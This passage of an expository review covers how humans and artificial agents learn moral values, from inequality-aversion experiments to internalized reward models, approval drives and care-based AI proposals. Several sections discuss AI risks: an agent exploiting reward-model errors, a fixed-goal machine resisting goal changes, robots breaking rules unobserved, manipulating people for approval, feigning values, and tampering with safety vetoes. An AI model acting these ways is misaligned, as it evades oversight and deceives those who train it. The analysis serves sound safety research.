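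Participants with the even-handed teacher became more willing to refuse offers that favoured them. Their refusal rate rose more than that of participants with the one-sided teacher, by 10 percentage points for offers of 70 cents and 15 points for offers of 90 cents. Their fairness ratings for these offers also fell by about one point more on a seven-point scale. The groups did not differ in how their responses to equal or disadvantageous offers changed, as expected, since both teachers treated those offers alike.

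#### Inferring a preference or reinforcing a response

Participants could have learned the teacher's wishes in two quite different ways. One is to reinforce responses. In the simplest model of this kind, the learner keeps a separate value $Q$ for accepting and for refusing each kind of offer. After each decision it updates the value of what it did:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \eta\,(R - Q)$$

$R$ is 1 if the teacher would have done the same and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the value of refusing an offer of 70 cents starts at 0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.3, one refusal that the teacher would also have made raises it to 0.65. The values for an offer of 90 cents don't change, because the learner treats that offer as a separate problem.

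The other way is to infer what the teacher cares about. Zhang and colleagues' preference-inference model assumes that accepting a share of $x$ cents is worth

$$U(x) = x - e\,\max(50-x,\,0) - g\,\max(x-50,\,0)$$

to the teacher, where $e$ measures her envy when she gets less and $g$ her guilt when she gets more. Refusing is worth nothing, so she refuses whenever $U(x)$ is negative. If she refuses 70 cents, then $70 - 20g$ must be below zero, and $g$ must be above 3.5. With that much guilt, accepting 90 cents would be worth less than $90 - 40 \times 3.5 = -50$, so she would refuse that too. The learner can predict this without having seen her respond to such an offer.

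Zhang and colleagues compared seven models, and preference inference best matched participants' decisions for the teacher. Even a model with fixed levels of envy and guilt, which learned nothing, did better than the three simplest reinforcement models. Another reinforcement model spread each lesson to similar offers, so that a lesson about 70 cents slightly affected the response to 75, but it also fitted less well than preference inference.

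This is evidence that people infer values, but the winning model has a flaw, which a reviewer pointed out in the reports eLife published with Zhang and colleagues' paper. The model adjusts its estimate of the teacher's envy or guilt only while that estimate conflicts with her responses, and it stops at the level where accepting and refusing are equally good. A learner who starts by accepting 30 cents on her behalf can therefore learn to refuse it at most about half the time, unless a single adjustment overshoots that level, whereas the teacher refused it 75 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues replied that they had found a better version, but they kept the original in the paper.

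The same reviewer pointed out that a learner could generalize without thinking about the teacher as a person. It could fit a curve that links the size of an offer to the right response, much as a child who has learned to fear rats may also fear rabbits. Zhang and colleagues replied that a curve with its lowest point at an equal split would already amount to a preference for fairness. This is reasonable within the game. But a learner who understands that the teacher dislikes having more than others should also expect her to object if a colleague does all the washing-up. The curve can't predict this because it only covers offers of money.

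#### How far the lesson carried over

A second experiment, with another 200 people, tested generalization directly. During the learning stage, participants got no feedback on the most extreme offers, 10 and 90 cents. Those with the even-handed teacher still became more likely to refuse 90 cents on her behalf. When they played for themselves again, the change in their refusal rate for 90 cents was 12 percentage points higher than in the other group. Participants therefore seemed to apply what they had learned to offers the teacher had never commented on, though only to more extreme splits of the same kind, in the same game.

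The 12 points are weaker evidence of adoption than they seem. As the reviewer noted, refusals of 90 cents did not rise significantly among people with the even-handed teacher. Refusals did fall among people with the one-sided teacher, who may have learned from her that taking the larger share is fine. The others may have learned nothing that affected their own choices.

The first experiment is more convincing on this point, because people refused advantageous offers more often after learning from the even-handed teacher, but not after learning from the one-sided one. But people may feel guiltier about large shares as a session goes on, whoever their teacher is, and a one-sided teacher could suppress this. Neither experiment had a group with no teacher, which would show whether that happens. Zhang and colleagues agree that stricter controls would help, but point out that a teacher with random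 preferences caused little change in an earlier experiment on disadvantageous offers. The eLife assessment of *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* rates the work as important and its evidence as incomplete.

The model also implies that people who infer a teacher's values more successfully should adopt more of them. In an early draft, Zhang and colleagues reported that participants who changed more when deciding for the teacher also changed more when deciding for themselves. They removed this analysis after reviewers objected that a gradual drift in everyone's behaviour would produce the same pattern. Their experiments therefore provide evidence that participants inferred the teacher's values and some evidence that they adopted them, but do not show that inferring the values led participants to adopt them.

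These experiments also didn't test whether people give more weight to the values of those they care about more. Each participant had one teacher, who had no name, history or relationship to them. Zhang and colleagues recommend studying the effect of who the teacher is, since they can't tell from their results whether participants would have learned better from someone they cared about, such as a sister.

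### Choosing whom to learn from

People can often choose whom they learn from. Morishita, Murawski and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?*, using a pilot with 20 young adults in Melbourne and a preregistered main experiment with 55. Participants had to find the best of three pictures, which paid out 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the time.

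In each of four rounds, participants watched two partners play 30 turns each and picked one to learn from. They then played 60 turns alongside that partner, with new pictures. On each turn they saw what the partner chose and whether it was rewarded, and then made their own choice without seeing its result. Participants believed the partners were earlier players, but both were computer programs. The programs learned in the same way, but one chose much more consistently. A number like $\beta$ in the 2017 model controlled this consistency, and was 20 for the consistent partner and 1.5 for the erratic one. With full knowledge of the odds, the consistent partner would pick the best picture 99 per cent of the time and the erratic one 46 per cent.

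Participants chose the consistent partner about 70 per cent of the time. Morishita and colleagues had expected them to prefer the erratic partner, who tries everything and so reveals more about all three pictures without the observer losing anything. To explain the result, they compared the effects of three of the partner's traits across both groups of participants. The partner's winnings had the strongest effect. Predictability, meaning how closely the partner's behaviour matched what the participant would have done, had about half that effect. How much the partner revealed about the options had no reliable effect.

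Consistent partners also won more, so the experiment cannot fully separate consistency from winning. Morishita and colleagues suggest giving future participants partners who explore to different degrees but win equally often. They also note that an erratic partner may just be tiring to follow.

An observer can copy a partner's choices or use the partner's results to work out which picture gives the best reward. Most participants did both, but those who preferred consistent partners relied more on copying. Among the 52 people who chose each type of partner at least once, the same person copied a consistent partner more than an erratic one, while their use of the partner's results changed much less. This suggests that the partner affected how people learned, but the analysis was exploratory and participants had picked their own partners.

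Participants were trying to learn which picture paid best, not what was moral. They already shared the partner's goal of winning and had no reason to care about one partner more than the other. The experiment shows that people let some teachers influence them more than others, but they did so because those teachers were more successful, and the 2017 model does not weight anyone's values by success. This supports giving the learner a separate measure of trust.

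Success is also much easier to see in this task than in morality, where there is no score. People may therefore judge moral teachers by other signs, such as whether they seem trustworthy or belong to the same group. Morishita and colleagues leave trust and political agreement to future work, but they cite research in which people learned more from observing those who shared their political views. That finding is closer to the model's prediction about in-groups, although it too concerns observational learning, not a change in moral values.

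### The missing test of concern

None of these researchers tested whether people adopt more of someone's moral values because they care about that person. Magid and Schulz varied closeness but did not measure whether participants adopted values. Zhang and colleagues measured something like adoption, without varying closeness. Someone could combine the two designs by telling participants that the even-handed teacher was their sister, a friend or a stranger, and giving them the same feedback in each case.

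The 2017 model predicts a large difference. Suppose a woman gives people in general a weight of 0.2, which is also the average among the people she cares about, and her concern for them adds up to 4. She then learns from a teacher who gives people in general a weight of 0.8. If the teacher is a stranger for whom she has a concern of 0.1, her best new weight is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8}{4.1} \approx 0.215.$$

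If the teacher is a friend for whom her concern is 1, the figure is 0.32, so the friend moves her about eight times as far. In the model, a stranger should barely affect her. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, an unnamed teacher made a difference of 10 to 15 percentage points in refusals within one session. Refusals and moral weights are on different scales, so this result does not contradict the model. But concern may matter less than the model assumes, or participants may have picked up a habit for the rest of the session rather than a value.

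A fair test would also need to separate concern from trust, since people tend to trust the friends they care about. Researchers could include people whom participants love but would not ask for advice, like a reckless younger brother, and people they respect but do not like. If the brother had no more influence on participants' values than a stranger, concern alone would not explain why people take on their friends' values.

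To find out whether a value lasts, researchers would have to test participants again weeks later, preferably in a different setting and without mentioning the teacher. None of the three teams did this. Zhang and colleagues measured participants' own choices straight after the lessons, and Magid and Schulz leave lasting changes in behaviour to future research. Magid and Schulz also suggest studying young children, for whom they think moral alchemy may matter most. All the participants in these experiments were adults, whereas the 2017 model is mainly about how children first acquire a moral theory. Researchers can randomly assign artificial agents to caregivers who reward them, which they cannot do with children.

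## Learning from a caregiver's approval

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) gave simulated agents a caregiver that rewarded some of their actions. Each agent learned to predict these rewards and, after the caregiver was gone, used its own predictions as rewards. It never compared its values with anyone else's.

Suppose a household robot learns only from praise, and its owner says "well done" each time it puts her brother first. If she goes abroad for a month and the robot keeps learning, it will learn that putting him first no longer brings praise, and it will stop. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that any system that learns by reinforcement has this problem. Children evidently avoid it, since they don't permanently lose their manners when their parents leave the room.

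The researchers gave their learner an internalized reward model to make the predictions. The learner's utility is

$$U = R_e + P\,R_s + (1-P)\,R_i,$$

where $R_e$ is the reward from the environment, $R_s$ is the caregiver's reward and $R_i$ is the model's prediction of it. $P$ is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards.

### Walking to the green square

The agent moves around a 5×5 grid that contains a green square and three obstacles, all in random places. It can turn on the spot or move forward, and each move forward reduces its reward by 0.045. The caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 when it reaches the green square. The agent loses 0.18 by walking four squares, so the trip yields a total of 0.22 if the caregiver is there, ignoring a slight discount for delay. Without the caregiver, the same trip yields −0.18, so the agent does better by staying where it is.

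Rong and Kleiman-Weiner removed the caregiver after 6,000 episodes of up to 20 steps each. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent had been improving steadily at the task, but it soon stopped reaching the green square. An agent with an internalized reward model kept reaching it as often as an agent whose caregiver stayed.

The reward model is a neural network that uses the state of the grid and an action to predict the reward the caregiver would give. It trains on the rewards the agent stored while the caregiver was present. Most actions earned no reward, so a network that always predicted zero would usually have been right. To counter this, each training batch contained a balanced mix of large and small rewards. Each time the number of rewards doubled, the network's error fell about tenfold.

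The researchers also tested whether an agent could use the model to learn something new. Agents spent 6,000 episodes with a caregiver on grids with one obstacle, then another 6,000 without a caregiver on grids with five. They were scored by the reward the caregiver would have given. Agents that kept learning from their own predictions did better than agents that stopped learning when the caregiver left. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of agents that still received the caregiver's real rewards, though ten runs of each kind may have been too few to detect a modest difference.

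The reward model transferred better than the behaviour because predicting approval is easier than deciding what to do. To choose a route, the agent has to work out a whole sequence of moves, and extra obstacles change that sequence. The reward model only has to recognize one good step. This also makes the new grids an easy test of whether values generalize, since they changed the route to the green square but not what the caregiver wanted. If a robot's owner praised it for putting her brother first, it would have to judge whether she would also approve of it putting a cousin first. The grids did not test that kind of judgement.

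### When the prediction is wrong

In another run of the same single-agent task, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the reward model on one twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward rose while the number of green squares it reached fell. The agent had found loops on the grid that the reward model wrongly scored as good, and it kept circling them.

If the tenfold rule held over this range, a twelvefold cut in data would multiply the model's error by nearly 4,000. An agent that maximizes the model's prediction also seeks out whatever the model rates highly, including what it rates highly by mistake. Practice then makes the behaviour worse, and with the caregiver gone, nobody corrects it. The agent cannot notice the failure either, because it is doing better than before by the only measure it has.

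A learner that leaves its caregiver too early therefore risks more than forgetting. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest a rule for when it is ready. If $B(n)$ is the benefit of a reward model trained on $n$ pieces of feedback, and $C(n)$ is what the feedback costs the caregiver and the learner, the learner should leave once

$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial n} < \frac{\partial C}{\partial n},$$

that is, once one more piece of feedback costs more than it is worth. The learner can hardly estimate the benefit for itself, since it depends on a future it hasn't seen. The researchers think that cultural evolution could do this for people, by settling how long a childhood usually needs to be. A developer would have to find the answer for a machine by testing.

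### Clearing someone else's path

In the last experiment, a green player was trying to reach a green square, but a boulder blocked the only way through. The learner could pick up and move the boulder, and the caregiver rewarded it only when the green player reached the square. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner removed the caregiver after 2,400 episodes. Learners without a reward model stopped helping, while those with one kept clearing the path on grids they had not seen before. The researchers compare this to the warm glow people feel when they do something kind.

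The learner has learned to find it rewarding when the green player arrives, but it has no estimate of the green player's welfare and no concern for that player in the 2017 model's sense. In this task, the caregiver and the green player happen to want the same thing. If the caregiver had rewarded the learner for walling the green player in, the same reward model would have preserved that preference just as well.

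The timing of praise can also mislead the learner. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner observe that a real caregiver would probably praise the learner as soon as it had moved the boulder, because the learner's part is done by then. Their learner would conclude that moving boulders is the goal. It would need some way to tell approval of a means from approval of an end, as would the robot that keeps visiting the owner's brother after the quarrel is over.

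The experiments did not explore another consequence of the utility formula. The formula multiplies the predictions by $1-P$, so they have no effect on utility while a caregiver is present. If the owner sold her robot to a neighbour who praised it for ignoring relatives, the neighbour's praise would be its only social reward, and everything it had internalized would drop out of its utility until the neighbour left. The robot would follow the wishes of whoever was present, whereas a child with a conscience can feel bad about doing something the people present applaud. To give the robot that capacity, a designer would have to let $R_i$ count alongside $R_s$ and decide how much weight it should have.

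### Approval from many raters

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner liken this kind of learning to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns from raters' comparisons of pairs of answers and its predictions are then used to train a language model. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) summarizes a 2025 essay by Brian Christian, who describes alignment methods as having moved from hand-coded behaviour to designed rewards, then to learning from demonstrations, and then to learning from people's preference judgements. Christian thinks this makes them more like raising a child, because the aim is an agent that can act on its own in a changing world.

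The raters differ from a caregiver in that the system has no attachment to them. To see what this changes, suppose several people judge the same action, and person $i$ gives it a reward of $r_i$ on each of $n_i$ occasions. A model that minimizes squared error, as the grid learner's does, will predict the average,

$$R_i^{\text{pred}} = \frac{\sum_i n_i\, r_i}{\sum_i n_i}.$$

External alignment also leads to a weighted average, but it weights each person by how much the learner cares about them, whereas this model weights each person by the number of judgements they give. If the owner rewards a visit to her brother with 0.4 on 30 occasions, and a neighbour gives it −0.4 on 10, the model predicts 0.2. If the neighbour judges it 90 times instead, the model predicts −0.2. A robot that cared only about its owner would stay at 0.4 however much the neighbour complained. Balancing the data as the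 researchers did would change these figures but would not bring in concern. Training on pairs of answers uses a different formula, but its standard form has no term for concern either, and a rater gains influence by supplying more comparisons.

A reward model that ignores who is speaking has the advantage that a demagogue's charm can't influence its output, and that strangers' judgements count as much as anyone else's. But with human feedback, the developer still chooses whose values count by hiring the raters and writing their instructions, whereas in the 2017 model the learner's attachments determine this.

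The two methods also use the reward model at different times. The grid learner needs it after the caregiver leaves, because it never stops learning and could otherwise unlearn what the caregiver taught. A language model whose weights stay fixed once people start using it cannot unlearn what its raters taught, so it does not need an internal source of approval. If developers build systems that go on learning from experience, those systems will face the same problem as the grid learner. Their reward models could also be unreliable in new situations. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner cite work by Tien and colleagues in which models trained on pairwise judgements often failed in such situations because they had learned features that merely correlated with what people liked.

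### Sympathy and approval in people

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner assume that their learner values social reward. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, has tried to explain why people value it. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with a built-in reward function. Pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and other people's feelings affect reward through a circuit that he thinks lies in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The circuit's effect depends on whether you see the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about you.

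| | They are not thinking about me | They are thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or idol | Sympathy Reward: I want them happy | Approval Reward: I want them to think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

Sympathy Reward resembles the 2017 utility function, in which other people's welfare adds to one's own, except that the drive responds to how people seem to be doing rather than how they are actually doing. Someone who feels bad about a friend's suffering can therefore get relief by helping or by looking away. Byrnes lists other ways to relieve the feeling, such as coming to see the sufferer as an enemy or as unimportant. He finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to suffering, which he explains partly by their liking to think of themselves as compassionate.

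Approval Reward can do this even when nobody else is there. Byrnes explains how using the example of a spider. Evolution could build a reward function that punishes the sight of a spider, but not one that directly detects a spider behind one's back. If the reward depended only on sight, a person near a spider would soon learn to feel fine by closing their eyes. Byrnes proposes that the brain also learns to predict its own built-in reactions, and that these predictions feed into the reward itself. Believing that a spider is near is then unpleasant, and stays so, even with closed eyes. In the same way, imagining a friend's admiration is pleasant, though less so than receiving it. The ordinary grid learner lacks this kind of prediction, like the person who feels fine with closed eyes, and the internalized reward model supplies it.

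*Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes's sequel, suggests that people may think about how they look to others thousands of times a day, often without noticing. If someone's friends admire baggy jeans, they feel a little pride when they put on a pair, even when alone. Over the years, this affects which desires people regard as their own. Suppose someone likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If their friends admire walkers, they will tend to see walking as what they truly want and reading as a bad habit, and if their friends are bookish, they will tend to see the reverse. The drive for approval therefore produces a meta-value without anyone comparing two lists of moral weights.

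These friends are the ones a person looks up to. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and take little notice of 40-year-olds, who presumably include their parents. If he is right, people learn from those they admire, who may not be those they love most. That would be another reason to separate trust from concern.

Unlike averaging, learning from approval can also lead to values that nobody around the learner yet holds. The first person to wear a new style of clothes isn't copying anyone, but still hopes that friends will like it. People can be guided by what their friends would admire if they saw it, even if those friends have never done it themselves. The admirer can even be imaginary. Byrnes notes that people sometimes stand by a principle that everyone around them scorns, and that they may care how a fictional character would judge them.

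One of Byrnes's readers objected that the drive for approval could not have started the punishment of people who break norms, because punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take it as a sign that the punisher values honesty. Byrnes replied that punishment could begin without any norm. If two sisters must share a meal and one argues for a dish the other dislikes, the other may get angry simply because it would spoil her evening. Once everybody has learned that such anger shows what a person cares about, people can display it to impress those they admire. The reader found this plausible, although Byrnes had not worked out how the brain comes to treat an annoying sister as an enemy.

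Byrnes has no direct evidence for the circuit. He says that the neuron groups he has in mind are, to his knowledge, unknown to science, and he argues largely from general principles of learning and everyday experience. Another reader complained that an idea which also explains why people save up for a car can be stretched to fit almost any behaviour. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* also defends the more general claim that approval teaches norms. It argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that norms spread this way. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, rejects the common view that people inherit mechanisms specialized for norms, and offers an account based on cultural evolution. Byrnes's circuit is not specialized for norms, so her argument does not count directly against it.

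### Building the drives into a machine

A reinforcement learning agent would have neither drive unless programmers put it into the reward function, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to do this yet. Language models behave somewhat as if they wanted approval, because they learn from what people write. Researchers disagree about whether this behavior would last in more powerful models. Byrnes takes no side, since he does not expect language models to reach human-level general intelligence.

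Byrnes's case for trying starts from the difference between people and a machine with a fixed goal. Such a machine has a reason to resist any change to its goal, because it would then be less likely to achieve the original one. People are often content for their values to change if their friends would respect the change, and they are uneasy about forcing help on somebody who dislikes it. Byrnes attributes both tendencies to Approval Reward and thinks sympathy would be dangerous without them. A powerful machine with sympathy alone would try to give everyone as much pleasure as possible, and might strap people to tables and keep them on heroin.

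He thinks an ordinary reward for good behaviour would not have the same effect. If a programmer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, the robot would learn to want to be seen following them, and would break them when it could do so unnoticed. The grid experiments could not reveal this problem because the simulated caregiver saw everything and never made a mistake, so reaching the square and appearing to reach it always earned the same response.

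One objection is that a very capable machine might manipulate people to win their admiration, because it could get more that way than by deserving it. Fear of exposure keeps many people honest, and such a machine would have less and less to fear. Byrnes takes this objection seriously, but he doesn't think all honesty depends on fear of the consequences. He reports that he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, and that he openly contradicts people even though it annoys them. Being honest is part of how he sees himself. Manipulation also wouldn't help a person who wants to live up to a fictional character's standards, because there is nobody to manipulate. Byrnes concludes that motives like these can survive a great imbalance of power but will not arise automatically.

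Adam Smith drew much the same distinction in the eighteenth century, between wanting praise and wanting to deserve it. By 2026 Byrnes was looking for a way to build a machine that wants to deserve praise. One route is for a learner to pick up a value because the people it admires hold it. He is wary of this route for machines because winning a person's approval always involves appearing to that person in a good light. It is also easier to learn to appear honest than to be honest.

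The other route starts from something the learner enjoys for its own sake. For example, a man who loves wine comes to admire people who know about it, and then takes pride in becoming one of them. Byrnes suggests giving a machine a built-in dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. It might come to admire clear and honest thinkers, and then take pride in being one, even if its conclusions were unwelcome. He would have this machine advise people about the dangers of advanced AI and leave the decisions to them. He expects the plan to fail, but prefers it because every alternative he has considered seems worse.

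Readers of Byrnes's work have raised two further difficulties. First, a machine might be able to rewrite the part of its mind that judges it, which people cannot do, and it could then approve of itself whatever it did. Byrnes shares this worry. Second, approval matters only to a learner that respects the person who gives it. People know a good deal about what animals like and dislike but seldom judge their own conduct by it. A machine far more capable than its makers might treat their approval the same way.

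Developers could not tell from good behaviour alone whether a machine had the drive for approval. Byrnes points out that a purely selfish agent could gain every advantage of wanting approval by acting as if it did whenever that was useful. Developers would have to examine what the machine does when it has nothing to gain, or how it works inside.

### Raising a machine to care

Christian expects the relationship to reverse eventually, with machines becoming more capable than people and looking after them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed since August 2025 that AI should have "maternal instincts" toward people. That November he said, "We have to make it care about us more than it cares about itself" (quoted in Balogh, 2026, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*), and that work on the idea had not really begun. Balogh argues that a machine has to learn care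 before it can give it, so in his version one neural network is the mother, a second is the child, and people are the third parties the child learns to look after.

He begins with a theorem about a learner whose objective and inputs leave out what happens to other people. Such a learner behaves the same way whichever outcomes we label as harm. For example, if a robot's reward depends only on its own tasks, labelling neglect as terrible instead of harmless doesn't change its training, so concern for others has to come from outside that objective.

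Balogh uses a small simulated world in which people become thirsty and ask a child agent for water, which it must serve within two steps. The water may be clean or poisoned. The child can hand it over, replace it, or work on its own task for a reward. A fixed list defines harm and assigns a grade of 0.2 for letting a deadline pass, 0 for giving anyone poisoned water, and 1 for everything else. The mother does not decide these grades. She stops the child when it proposes something harmful and carries out the right action in its place, while the child learns a measure that reproduces her judgements.

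The measure looks ahead. If $C(s,a)$ is the smallest level of harm the child can be sure of not exceeding after action $a$ in situation $s$, the measure should equal

$$g^*(s,a) = 1 - C(s,a).$$

Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the child works on its own task, it harms nobody at that moment but leaves only one step, which is too few to replace the water and then serve it. Missing the deadline becomes unavoidable, so the action scores 0.2. Replacing the water is the only action that scores 1. The child may then choose only among actions that score at least 0.5 or, if there are none, among those with the highest score. It takes whichever of these it values most.

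Balogh uses a veto because it blocks a harmful action however much the child would gain from it, while softer methods fail once the child's own rewards are large enough. If the child multiplied the value of each action by its score, a harmful action worth 20 to the child with a score of 0.2 would come out at 4, and would beat a helpful one worth 3. A fixed penalty works only if the child's possible gains are limited.

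After the mother left, Balogh tested the children with new people and larger rewards for their own tasks. In a second small world, where the child prepares a reply before saying it, he used further training to push the network's internal representations of harmless and harmful replies closer together. The system accepted a learning step only if the child could still tell the two apart by a set margin. Protected networks completed all 270 speech episodes without a harmful word and caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. When Balogh removed the look-ahead, avoidable lapses returned. A conventional safety filter that also looks ahead made the same decisions, and he does not claim to have invented a better filter.

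The results show that a learned standard can last after its teacher leaves and through further training, in worlds small enough to check completely. The measure in the water world needs only 27 values, one for each kind of situation and action, and they apply whether there are two people or a hundred. The child must also receive a correct description of each situation and know what its actions lead to. In a larger world the measure would contain errors, and a child looking for the best permitted action would tend to find any harmful actions the measure wrongly permitted. The loops in the grid experiment came from a similar search.

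The child also differs from Hinton's machine in what it wants. Its own reward is unchanged, and the veto stops it from acting on that reward at other people's expense. Hinton thinks that a caring machine could switch off its care but would not want to. Balogh has no general result on whether the child would keep the mechanism, and his guarantees assume that the child cannot tamper with it. If the child held back only because it could not remove the veto, its relationship to people would be some way from the one Hinton has in mind, which is like a mother's to her baby.

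Even a machine that cared in the full sense might not care ethically. Rousse, who does not discuss Hinton, argues that caring is in itself "morally neutral". To care about something is for it to matter to you, and members of a drug cartel care about their business as truly as the doctors of Médecins Sans Frontières care about theirs. Rousse thinks ethical care must also respect things like people's autonomy and a ban on dominating them, so that what matters to one group remains answerable to the claims of others.

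Hinton could answer that he means caring about people's welfare, which excludes the cartel's kind of caring. But that answer doesn't specify which people. Mothers favour their own children, sometimes to the great detriment of other children, and a machine devoted to its owner's family could treat strangers very badly. It could also harm the family. Christian worries that a capable machine might spoil the people it looks after and make them passive. He points out that a good carer sometimes refuses what a person wants for their own good, and such a refusal can become a way of dominating them.

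Balogh's child has no favourites, because an action's score is the lowest of its scores for the people it affects. But this rule doesn't tell the child how to choose between people. If the owner's brother and a stranger both needed water at once, and the child could reach only one of them, every harmless-looking option would leave somebody thirsty and score 0.2. The rule would then let the child serve either of them, or neither, depending on its own reward. Balogh treats worlds with two requests separately, as cases where the original description of situations can leave out something that matters. Here, the child lacks a set of moral weights for the brother and the stranger, and neither the mother nor the list of harms contains one.

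## Learning a community's values by watching its members

A robot could also take its moral weights from the people around it, without having a caregiver or an attachment to anyone. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a machine should pick up the values of the community where it works, much as a child does, because values differ too much between cultures for a single moral code to suit them all. They tried this by applying inverse reinforcement learning to real people's behaviour in a cooking game. They wanted agents to learn altruism, which means helping someone even though doing so leaves the helper worse off.

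### Onions for a stranger

The game is a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen against the clock. Two chefs work in separate halves of the kitchen for a 60-second round. Each chef puts three onions in a pot, collects the soup in a bowl and delivers it for 10 points. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right has to walk much further for them. The left-hand chef can leave an onion on a counter between the two halves, which saves the other chef the walk but takes time the left-hand chef could have spent making soup.

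Participants did not know that a computer program controlled the other chef. In the first and third rounds they played on the left, and the program called for help whenever it passed the shared counter empty-handed. In the second round they played on the right, and the program gave onions to a random half of the participants and nothing to the rest.

The participants were 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Oliveira and colleagues expected the Latino participants to share more, because earlier research describes Latinos in the US as more collectivist on average. In the first round, Latino participants gave away 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants gave away 0.14. By the third round, the gap was no longer statistically significant. People who had received onions in the second round roughly doubled their sharing, while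 the others' sharing hardly changed.

### Rewards recovered from the game

The researchers cut each player's first round into short sequences. Each sequence began when the player picked up an onion and ended when they put it in their own pot or on the shared counter. Of the 2,958 sequences, 476 (16 per cent) ended in sharing. One agent learned from the Latino participants' sequences and another from the White participants'. For comparison, the researchers trained a third agent only on sequences that ended in sharing and a fourth only on those that did not.

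Each agent's reward function was a small neural network that scored the state of the kitchen using 18 numbers, such as the agent's position and whether the other chef had an onion. Training starts with an arbitrary reward function and finds the behaviour that earns the most reward. It then compares how often the agent and the human players reach each state. If the players stand at the shared counter with an onion more often than the agent does, training raises the reward for similar states. Repeating this brings the agent's behaviour closer to the players' average.

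Both groups' reward functions assigned a high value to onions in one's own pot, which is the point of the game. They differed mainly in the value they assigned to the other chef having an onion. On a scale where an onion in one's own pot is worth 1, the other chef having one was worth 0.27 to the agent trained on Latino participants and 0.08 to the agent trained on White participants.

Oliveira and colleagues also calculated a sharing ratio for each agent by dividing the average reward per step on a trip to share an onion by the average reward per step on a trip to cook one. The Latino-trained agent had a higher ratio than the White-trained agent, and both ratios fell between those of the two comparison agents. Even the agent that had only seen selfish play had a ratio above zero, because a sharing trip includes some of the same rewarded states as a cooking trip, such as holding an onion.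 The ratio can therefore be used to rank the agents, but it doesn't measure the fraction of its onions that an agent would give away.

### New kitchens and a different task

The researchers then applied the same reward functions to six new kitchens without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two and about the same number in one. The Latino-trained agent had the higher sharing ratio in all six, so the difference did not depend on the original floor plan. But the researchers did not compare the agents with people playing in these kitchens, so the test does not show whether either agent responded as its group would when helping took more steps.

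In the last task, one agent began with 5 units of money and a poorer agent with 2. At each of 100 steps, both paid expenses of 1 or 2 units, and the first agent chose whether to donate 1 unit. Every six to ten steps, the first agent received 5, 10 or 15 units and the poorer one received 2. The researchers matched this task to the kitchen task by hand, so that "onions in my pot" became "I have money" and "the other chef has an onion" became "the other agent has money". They kept the rewards from the kitchen task and added a penalty of 1 for running out of money.

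As a simplified example, suppose a donation would keep the poorer agent from being penniless for one step but would raise the donor's own risk of being penniless for one step by $p$. The Latino-trained agent would gain 0.27 from donating and lose $2p$ on average, because a penniless donor loses its reward of 1 and also receives the penalty of 1. It should therefore donate if $p$ is below 13.5 per cent, while the White-trained agent should donate only if $p$ is below 4 per cent. In the simulations, the Latino-trained agent donated more often, and both agents tended to donate when they had plenty and the other had run out.

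This result follows almost directly from 0.27 being larger than 0.08, once the researchers have decided that money corresponds to onions. No participants played the donation game, so the study doesn't show whether people make the same connection. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing this, and say that a mismatch would mean the agents were culturally misaligned. As a reason to expect a mismatch, they mention that Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when it was framed in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

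### What two averages can show

The groups differed in the first round, but the difference was small compared with the differences within them. The reported test implies that group membership accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in how much people shared. If a robot used the Latino group's average to predict how much a new Latino owner would share, its squared error would be about 4 per cent smaller than if it ignored her ethnicity.

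*Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8 per cent of the variation. Men shared more than women, and this effect was twice the size of the difference between the ethnic groups. The ethnic difference remained after the researchers controlled for gender, but the agents learned from play that was not adjusted for gender. Women made up 78 per cent of the White participants and 52 per cent of the Latino participants, so if gender had twice the effect of ethnicity, about a third of the unadjusted gap between the groups would come from gender. Sorting the same players by gender would probably have produced two agents that differed more.

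Every player in the game earned $2 whatever their score, so giving away an onion lost them points but no money. The researchers acknowledge that this may have widened the gap between the groups. The measure they used to compare the groups also depends partly on cooking speed. A player who gives away one onion scores 0.5 on it after delivering two soups, but 0.2 after delivering five. Collectivist cultures are supposed to put the group's welfare first, but players couldn't tell whether the other chef belonged to their group. In terms of the 2017 model, the game could provide some evidence about the weights on all people and on reciprocity, but none about the weight on kin.

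The experiment shows that inverse reinforcement learning can detect a modest difference in average behaviour between two groups of people and express it as a difference in reward. Oliveira and colleagues call it a proof of concept, which is fair. To learn about a culture's morality, they would need many more situations, including some in which helping a stranger means letting down a relative.

### What a value means and how much it matters

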